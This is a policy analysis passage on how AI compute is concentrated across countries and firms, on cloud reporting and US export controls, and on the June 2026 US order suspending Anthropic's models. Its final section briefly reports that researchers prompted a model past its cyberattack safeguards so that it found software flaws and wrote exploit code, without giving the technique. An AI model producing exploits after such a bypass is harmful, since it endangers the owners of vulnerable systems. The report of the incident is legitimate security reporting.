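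China's share is the least certain. In the same dataset it rises from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then falls to 15% by March 2025. The researchers don't know whether the peak was real. Their sample is small enough that a single large machine can noticeably change a country's share. Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system with more than 100,000 chips, may have done so. The researchers included it although they weren't sure its processors, which mainly do ordinary computing, count as AI chips.

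If the dataset covered 20% of China's capacity in 2022 and 10% of everyone else's, China's true share was 25%. If the coverage was reversed, its share was 57%. Applying the same two corrections to the 15% figure for March 2025 gives 8% or 26%. China's share could therefore have stayed at about 25%, but only if the dataset over-represented China in 2022 and under-represented it in 2025. The comparison with Chinese market data suggests that the dataset over-represented China at the end of 2024, so China's share has probably fallen since 2022, though how high it peaked is unknown.

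Computing power was concentrated in a few countries before the AI boom. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and finds that the top 5% of countries held 58% of capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. Owners submit their results voluntarily, so the list is a poor guide to company machines. The top 5% of today's 56 countries is only about three countries. If the calculation used only the countries on the list in each year, the top group was smaller in 1993, and part of the rise could come from adding a country to it.

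Even with perfect data, two indices can show concentration moving in opposite directions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) studies business ties between AI companies and tracks three measures of concentration from December 2022 to June 2026. The share of the top tenth of companies trended roughly upward, as did the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all holders are equal and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. The paper concludes that concentration is rising. But its third measure, the effective number of companies, also trended upward, which indicates less concentration.

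All three measures can rise when many small companies enter. If ten equal firms share a market, the HHI is 1,000 and the Gini is 0. If ninety newcomers then win 1% of the market between them, the HHI falls to 980, while the Gini rises to about 0.89 and the top tenth's share rises from 10% to 99%. The ten original firms are almost exactly as powerful as before, so the HHI describes the market better for security purposes.

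### When one holder grows faster than the total

Suppose a holder's stock grows by a factor *a* each year while the world total grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years the holder has *a*ᵗ times its original stock and the world has *g*ᵗ times its own, so

share = initial share × (*a* ÷ *g*)ᵗ

A fixed stock of chips is the case where *a* is 1.

When data give growth rates for two groups that together make up the whole, the ratio of their shares is easier to follow, because it is multiplied each year by the ratio of their growth rates. Epoch AI reports that private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the private-to-public ratio grew 1.5-fold a year. The ratio was 40 to 60 in 2019, so six years of growth at that rate would bring it to 7.6 to 1, or a private share of 88%. The dataset's figure is 80%, or 84% if we leave out machines with both public and private owners.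 Rounding in the two growth rates could account for most of the remaining gap.

Epoch AI applies the first formula to the future. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so it reaches 40% after

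log(40 ÷ 20) ÷ log(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years

and 80% after 4.8. The table takes the world's starting stock as 1.

| Year | Two firms' stock | World stock | Their share | Their part of that year's new chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 9 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 27 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 51.2 | 81 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 204.8 | 243 | 84% | 95% |

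In the sixth year the two firms would need 126% of the world's new chips, so the first assumption to fail is that they can keep quadrupling while the world only triples. That assumption is already strained in year three, when they would take more than half of all new chips.

From then on, either their growth slows towards the world's rate or their demand raises world production. In the second case, they could keep quadrupling their compute, but their share would stop rising. Epoch AI doubts that the world could pay for such growth for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To sustain fourfold growth in world compute, that spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029.

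The forecast is also very sensitive to growth rates, which are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute in two ways, from the electrical power of its data centres and from its spending on cloud services. For the end of 2025 the two estimates nearly agree, at 1.74 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents respectively, but for the end of 2024 they are 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. If the world total triples each year, a firm doubles its share in 1.7 years at the faster rate and in about nine years at the slower one. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, but one year's growth is weak evidence for a five-year forecast by either method.

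### Chips that are not running yet

Changes in the delay between delivery and operation can create false trends. If the stock of sold chips triples each year, about 76% of those chips are running when the delay is one quarter, and 58% when it is two. If the industry cut its delay from two quarters to one within a year, the stock of running chips would grow almost fourfold while the stock of sold chips tripled.

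Early in 2025, overheating server racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months. CoreWeave had told investors that it needed about three months to install new hardware, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Working capacity may therefore have grown faster than sales in 2025.

Shares based on sales are also wrong if some owners install chips faster than others. If two companies buy the same number of chips, but one installs them at once and the other after six months, sales figures give each company half, while the faster one has 63% of the running chips. Even for Meta, which has bought a large part of its fleet from a single supplier, Epoch AI can only say that between 62% and 91% of the chips were running at the end of 2025.

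Applying one typical delay to every chip doesn't fix this. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start immediately. If the stock triples every year, 56% of all chips are running, but applying the typical one-year delay to every chip gives an estimate of 33%.

### What a yearly snapshot misses

Two industries could have identical market shares every December, with the top five companies holding 71%, even if one keeps the same five leaders for a decade and the other has five new ones each year. Any index calculated from a single year's shares would be the same for both. But only in the first can a company make long-term plans based on its position, or a government know years ahead which companies to order to cut somebody off. A simple check is to count how many of this year's top five were also in the top five three years ago.

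How stable the ranking in AI compute appears depends on whether one tracks owners or users. SpaceXAI was probably fifth among developers at the end of 2025. Besides leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, its parent company agreed in 2026 to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month. These deals change the ranking of users within months without changing the ranking of owners.

The length of rivals' contracts matters because a newcomer can rent only what others have not already reserved. Epoch AI cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which calls five-year contracts typical for large customers. If every rented chip starts on a five-year contract when it is installed, and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, most contracts are recent and only about 1.4% of the rented chips become available in the next twelve months. A newcomer would then have to rely almost entirely on new chips.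 The best indicator of a lock-in is therefore how much of next year's production existing holders have already reserved, which few companies publish.

Some users can switch computing providers more easily than others. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of the power used by Anthropic's fleet, with Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs making up the rest. Software written for one of these chips usually needs work before it runs well on another, and Anthropic has already done that work for all three. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips. It could move to more providers, since most of them have Nvidia chips, but a failure at Nvidia would hurt it more. An inspector could measure how easily each large user can switch by asking it to move a real job to a second provider and timing the move.

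Snapshots also attribute each chip to its current user. In a crisis, an owner might have a contractual right to take its chips back, or a government might requisition them. The capacity each party could lawfully take over within thirty days could be quite different from the capacity it uses now.

### A share weighted by time

One way to put duration into a measure of concentration is to multiply each holder's capacity by the number of months for which its access is guaranteed. The following formula is a construction for illustration, not an established index:

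duration-weighted share = (capacity × guaranteed months) ÷ (sum of the same product for all holders)

Suppose two states each have 100,000 H100-equivalents. State A owns its chips, which have four years of useful life left, while State B rents month to month. A snapshot gives each state 50% of the combined capacity. Multiplying chips by months of remaining access gives A 4.8 million chip-months and B 100,000, so A's share is 98% and B's is 2%.

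That result is too extreme for many purposes. Someone planning for a three-month emergency doesn't care who has the chips in year four, so it makes sense to ignore months beyond the planning period.

| Period in question | State A (owner) | State B (monthly renter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 50% | 50% |
| Three months | 75% | 25% |
| One year | 92% | 8% |
| Four years | 98% | 2% |

Later months also matter less in a race. If each month's weight falls in line with 2.6-fold yearly growth of the world's stock, the four-year shares become 93% and 7%.

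However, the formula leaves out the landlord, who gets B's chips back after a month. If those chips also have four years of life left, the landlord has them for the other 47 months. Counting the landlord, A has 50% of the total, B has 1% and the landlord has 49%. If the landlord is a company that A's government can give orders to, A effectively has 99%. A state that rents from its rival's companies is therefore in a worse position than one that rents from a neutral country, although its own share is 1% in both cases.

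The weighted share measures guaranteed access and doesn't account for how likely access is to continue. B may have renewed its lease every month for ten years, and in peacetime it will probably keep doing so. A's guarantee also depends on its control of the building. The weighted share is therefore more useful for planning against a breakdown in relations than for predicting who will train what next year. At Colossus 1, it would assign all access beyond Anthropic's notice period to SpaceX.

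### Where the data could come from

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Total stock, main buyers | Tenants, location, date of first use |
| Power capacity | Approximate size of a working fleet | Type of chip, share of time in use |
| Satellite images | When a site grows | Who uses it, and on what terms |
| Company filings | Spending, some lease terms and commitments | Most details, most private companies |
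| Reports by cloud providers | Customers, hours of use, contract dates | Owners' private clusters, unless the rules cover them |

Researchers get the best results by combining these sources. Epoch AI took the chip counts for the two Colossus sites from SpaceX's statements, then used a model based on satellite images to estimate that Colossus 2 was still at its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026. Of the public sources, only filings provide much information about duration. Meta, for example, reported binding commitments of $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. These figures cover more than cloud contracts, but they show that Meta has reserved some capacity for years ahead.

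No public source fully lists who rents how much computing power and until when. Cloud providers have that information because they need it for billing.

### Reports by cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they already require banks to check customers and airlines to keep passenger records. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each large customer uses. As verifiers, they would check who the customer is and whether its work matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers that break the rules.

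The duties would apply only to the few customers working at the scale of the most advanced AI. They would also apply to companies such as Meta that supply compute to their own laboratories, since otherwise a developer could avoid the duties by owning its data centre.

Providers can do much of this measurement without reading anyone's files. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to calculate how many operations a job took and to tell large-scale training from inference. To learn what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, a provider would need the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

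The record-keeping role matters most for measuring concentration. A useful report would list each large customer's capacity and the contract's end date and notice period, all of which are needed to calculate a duration-weighted share. Customers could still hide by splitting their work among providers or moving it to a country with no such rules, so Heim and colleagues think many countries need to adopt the scheme.

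The US has taken steps towards this and partly reversed them. The 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train powerful models. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring the reports to include the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*).

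A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres abroad must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by parties in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips for a data centre need a licence if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in those places. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a softer bill before Congress, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. Both the rule and the bill aim to find forbidden customers, so neither would produce a regular count of all large customers.

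The main objection is privacy. Lu argues that the government may be conducting an unreasonable search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment if it makes a cloud provider decrypt a customer's data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell services in which even the provider can't read the customer's data, and people who pay for such protection can reasonably expect privacy. Forcing a provider to write decryption software might also violate the First Amendment, because US courts have treated code as speech. Lu also criticises the 2024 proposal because it makes providers judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks but doesn't explain how they could know this from the outside.

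These arguments are much weaker against simple counts. Lu thinks that requiring reports of processing power and training time is probably lawful, because customers have already shared those facts with the provider. Chip numbers and contract dates seem similar. The privacy objection, though strong against using providers to inspect what a model can do, is therefore weak against using them to measure who holds compute and for how long.

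Foreign governments have a separate reason to object to a register in Washington. It would show which of their ministries rely on American clouds and when each contract expires, which a US official would want to know before threatening to cut off a ministry's access. Heim and colleagues expect that oversight could make it harder for US providers to win foreign public-sector customers. Each country could instead collect its own reports and publish only totals, but outsiders couldn't check those totals.

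## Export rules that sort countries by trust

A government that controls the supply of chips can ration access to them without a register of who rents computing power. The United States does this with export licences. The seller of an advanced AI chip may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), depending on where the chip is going, which company will use it and how many chips are in the order. The same rules apply to resale abroad and to transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to chips made abroad with certain US technology or equipment, so the United States can regulate a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia.

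### Speed limits in the 1990s

The US government first sorted countries into tiers for exports of "high-performance computers" in 1996. Countries in Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy almost any machine without a licence. Those in Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed a licence for machines capable of more than 10,000 million theoretical operations a second. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit in the same unit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

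By 2002 the government had raised the Tier 3 limit to 190,000, which is 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, a rate of doubling every 15 months. It had little choice, because ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the government restricted its export. Buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster more powerful than the single machines the rules were meant to stop.

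### Three groups of countries and a cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule dealt with clusters by limiting the quantity of chips as well as their speed. As a baseline, it required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and it then treated three groups of countries differently.

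The first group was 18 close allies and partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Companies based there could import chips without a licence if their parent company was also from the group or from the United States. They also had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission.

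Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were at the other extreme. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to them or to their companies' branches elsewhere.

Every other country was in the middle group, including Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and most members of the European Union. BIS would normally approve licences for these countries until each reached a cap, and after that it would refuse them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the cap as 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

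790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

A government that gave satisfactory security assurances could get its cap doubled. Small orders did not need a licence and, according to the White House, did not count towards the cap.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap for a middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same cap with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
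| Order by an allied buyer above which BIS had to receive the certificate first | 253,000,000 | 16,000 |
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Shipment under the small-order exception that required notice to BIS | 3,200,000 | 200 |

A country that put its full allowance of 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 39% of their 16-bit peak could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The rule also controlled exports of models trained with more operations than that. At the same rate, the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations used to train GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 19 months. The cap would have let a middle-group country train large models, but not keep up with the leading American developers.

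Under the small-order exception, ten separate buyers each importing 1,700 H100s a year could together have acquired 51,000 in three years, slightly more than the country's cap. This fits BIS's aim of preventing large clusters in risky places, since ten small clusters are a poor substitute for one large one. But the exception would also have given smugglers a reason to set up multiple companies.

### Trusted operators

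Data-centre companies could escape the country caps by becoming "validated end users". BIS offered two kinds of authorisation.

A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the excluded group without a licence for each shipment. The company could put at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

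Companies from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which was valid for one country and, according to the White House, limited each company to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Companies from allied countries could also apply for one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists some of the conditions: strict standards for cybersecurity, ownership, staff and suppliers, including a demanding security standard that the US government uses for its own cloud services. The owner of the chips had to apply. Hogan Lovells explains that if the owner had a universal authorisation and another company operated the chips, the operator needed one too. BIS also wanted 180 days' notice before a company with a universal authorisation shipped chips to a new site.

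The percentage limits would have let large American companies place many chips abroad. A US company with five million H100-equivalents, roughly Google's holding at the end of 2025, could have placed 2.5 million abroad, including 1.25 million outside the allied group and 350,000 in a single middle-group country. If that country were Poland, the company's data centres there could have held seven times the national cap of 50,000. Polish companies without their own authorisation would have had to share that cap.

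The American company's allowance would also have grown with its fleet. If the fleet grew 2.6-fold a year, 7% of it would be about 2.4 million H100-equivalents after two years. The country's cap would still be 50,000 unless its government negotiated a higher one. The rule therefore gave middle-group countries much more access to computing power than control over it.

### The case for the caps and the objections

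BIS's main argument was that chips can leak from any country. It pointed to credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. If BIS required licences only for a few suspicious countries, such purchases would move to other countries, which a worldwide requirement would prevent. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even in an allied country with good export controls, and thought the risk might be greatest for the largest and newest models.

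The rule also had a commercial purpose. BIS argued that the world would get the full benefit of AI only if trustworthy foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, and that American developers would need large clusters abroad to serve their customers. With fixed caps and authorisations, both groups were supposed to know what to expect for three years. In return for access, data-centre owners would have to protect their chips and models better, which the US government can't easily make foreign companies do in any other way.

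Chip and cloud companies objected strongly. Nvidia complained that the government had written more than 200 pages of rules in secret and would be managing sales of ordinary data-centre hardware worldwide. Microsoft, which was well placed to get a universal authorisation, supported the security standards but opposed the country caps. It argued that customers in the middle group would doubt that they could get enough American computing power in future and would turn to China.

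That last argument was weak for the three years the caps covered. Huawei made only a small share of the world's AI chips, and China's own developers wanted more than they could get, so there was little Chinese capacity for Poland or India to buy. The argument was stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects American limits to continue has a reason to help a rival supplier grow, even if that supplier's chips are worse at first.

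Allies in the middle group objected to how BIS had sorted them. The European Commission said it was concerned that the rule restricted some member states and not others, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. The division was awkward within the EU's single market, where most goods move freely between member states. A Dutch cloud company could import 20,000 H100s without a licence, but under its certificate it couldn't move them to its own data centre in Warsaw without US permission.

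BIS could reasonably treat countries differently based on the quality of their customs services or security agencies. But it gave Portugal the same cap as countries with far weaker controls, and as India, which has more than a hundred times Portugal's population. A cap based on each country's record of diversion, or on the size of its economy, would have been easier to defend to an ally.

### Eighteen months on the books

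Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement came amid protests from industry and allies.

No full replacement appeared for a year and a half. The rule stayed in the published regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some only repeated earlier guidance. BIS rescinded most of it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so it can still regulate chips made in Taiwan wherever they go. It also kept an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for development, manufacture and storage.

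The caps therefore never limited anyone's purchases, and there is no evidence from practice on whether they would have worked.

### From buying chips to renting them

The November 2026 rule concerns a gap in the older controls, under which Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could usually rent them. Since 2023 these companies have needed a licence to buy the chips, even for their offices and data centres outside China. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw US guidance on this licence requirement in June 2026 as a clarification of existing law.

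In January 2009, when few people used cloud computing, BIS issued a legal opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries where it could not have sent the chips.

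According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Singapore-based Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The new rule controls remote access by regulating the chips, and still doesn't treat the access itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS will decide on applications case by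 case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The same limit is about 2,400 A100s or 340 B200s. If each H100 costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, $1 billion buys 25,000 of them, or 33 times the limit. The limit is therefore low enough to cover an operator on Megaspeed's scale.

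Several provisions make it harder to get around the limit:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the capacity of sites that are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. An operator can't stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of ten linked sites.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then rents a significant number to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale.
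- **Chips inside other products.** US export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content. That exemption doesn't apply here, so building a controlled chip into a foreign server does not free it from the rule.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily shut down a data centre in Johor, but it can stop the owner from buying the next generation of chips. The threat is much weaker for an operator that plans to close or to keep using only its existing hardware.

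Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs recommendation systems and also develops language models, and both can run on the same kinds of chips. An operator would have to keep track of what its customer was using the chips for.

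The preamble by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity" receiving significant computing power. The difference matters to an operator with many small customers. An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms is over the limit if BIS adds them together, but far below it if BIS counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity they provide to these customers from the capacity they provide to others, and recommends that industry comment on how BIS adds up capacity.

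### A threshold without a clock

The BIS rule applies whenever access to compute exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, a measure of speed, regardless of how long the access lasts. BIS describes the rule as covering significant "volumes" of compute, which could wrongly suggest that the threshold is a total number of operations.

The table compares four rentals by a Chinese company from a single data centre. It assumes that each H100 performs 384 trillion operations a second, the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1.

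| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? | Chip-days | Total operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,600 H100s for one day | 120 million | Yes | 7,600 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 H100s for a weekend | 15.8 million | Yes | 2,000 | 6.6 × 10²² |
| 750 H100s for 100 days | 11.9 million | No | 75,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 750 H100s for one year | 11.9 million | No | 273,750 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |

The year-long rental provides 36 times as much computation as the one-day rental of 7,600 chips, but only the one-day rental needs a licence. The 100-day rental provides about as much computation as SK Telecom budgeted for training A.X K1. At the best speed SK Telecom measured, that training would take about 130 days on 750 chips. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size abroad without anyone applying for a licence.

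At the planned speed, 750 H100s would need more than a hundred years to perform the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model. No practical rental is long enough to make up for so few chips, so the speed limit works well enough for the largest models without a time limit.

Short rentals are also a concern because inference can be urgent. A group breaking into a network might prefer 200 copies of a model for one day to 20 copies for ten days, and a limit on total computation would treat the two alike. The speed limit is also easier to apply, since an operator knows on the first day how many chips a customer has, but not how often the customer will renew.

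BIS could keep the speed limit and add a limit on chip-days. With a limit of 100,000 H100 chip-days a year, for example, a customer could use about 270 H100s all year, or 750 for a little over four months. That would still allow one run of A.X K1's size, so stopping such runs would require a lower limit. Providers could apply a chip-day limit cheaply using their billing records, but customers could avoid it by splitting a long rental among several providers.

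Customers can already divide their work this way under the speed limit. A company that rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators has 7,500. It would struggle to train one large model across them, and if it connected the sites closely enough to do so, the sites might count as linked. Running a trained model is much easier, because separate copies don't need to communicate. At about 40 chips per copy, the ten sites could run more than 180 copies of a large model.

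The fixed limit will also become outdated, as the limits of the 1990s did. With each new generation, it takes fewer chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP, so the rule will cover ever smaller orders, and industry will probably ask BIS to raise the limit. But better methods let customers do more with the same computing power, which will give BIS grounds to lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then in three years 750 H100s will be able to do what takes about 17,000 today.

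### Five countries and an exception for American companies

The other main part of the November rule brings back restrictions by country, but for far fewer countries. Exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally requires a licence, even if no Chinese company will use them. There is an exception for American companies. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

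All five were in the middle group in 2025, but the current rules differ greatly from the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland, Switzerland and India no longer face a national cap, and the five countries have no published cap. BIS can approve more than 50,000 H100s for Malaysia, or none. This lets the US government respond more flexibly to evidence about a particular buyer, but the buyer is less able to predict how many chips it will get.

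Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If a Malaysian company and Microsoft built identical data centres next to each other, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence for its chips. Both would still need a licence to rent more than 758 H100s' worth of capacity to a Chinese customer.

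The exception makes sense if the main concern is control. The US government can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, and the American company has much more to lose. But the exception gives the hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors. Host countries get data centres, but American companies decide who can use them. Singapore and Thailand, both close security partners of the United States, may find that hard to accept.

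The rule also covers chips that a company in one of the five countries designs for itself. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless the designer or manufacturer can show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to do so. Without this change, a company that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips might have asked TSMC to make similar ones.

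BIS says governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies involved could be put on the Entity List, a register of parties that need a licence for many US goods. These threats are meant to give host governments a reason to investigate data centres that bring them investment, since few have much reason to do so otherwise.

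### Early assessments of enforcement and cost

The rule is only weeks old, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so assessments of it are mostly predictions.

The way the government wrote the rule raises doubts about its enforcement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish the rule.

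That is his inference, but other evidence supports it. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. Commerce's bureau now has to review the applications and find the violators. If its leaders still dislike the rule, they could leave it in place but approve most licences or investigate few cases.

Enforcement will be difficult even for a willing agency. A Chinese company can rent through an intermediary with no obvious connection to it, and computing power is easier to smuggle than chips because no hardware crosses a border. But a large rental leaves more records than a smuggled shipment of chips. The operator has to bill someone every month, and thousands of chips in use produce network traffic and a steady demand for electricity.

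Morrison Foerster expects effects across many industries. Data-centre operators will have to check their customers, rewrite contracts and perhaps divide their networks, and chip sellers will have to find out what their buyers' customers are doing. The firm also warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could therefore face questions about its earlier rentals as well as a deadline in February.

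The rule could also do harm by provoking retaliation. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule became public. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that controls should be looser because American companies hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. Chinese customers who lose access to rented Nvidia chips will have more reason to buy from Huawei. For now Huawei can't make enough chips to replace them, so the rule should leave Chinese developers with less computing power in its first years if BIS enforces it.

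## When an ally can lose access: withdrawal, priority and guarantees

An ally that meets every condition in the export rules may still have only conditional access, meaning it can use a supplier's chips or models until the supplier decides otherwise. The supplier is usually a company, but its government can make that decision for it. Allies can lose access in two main ways. The supplier's government can order a withdrawal, as the US government did in June 2026, or it can give domestic buyers priority when chips are scarce.

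### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government then learned of the researchers' report.

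On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department doesn't publish these letters, and they usually concern specific foreign buyers, according to the legal site Just Security. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

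The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, even though the letter didn't require it to cut off Americans. Customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds lost them at the same time because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the model's developer. Anthropic's older models kept working.

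Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the department dropped the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored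 Fable 5 worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after switching it off.

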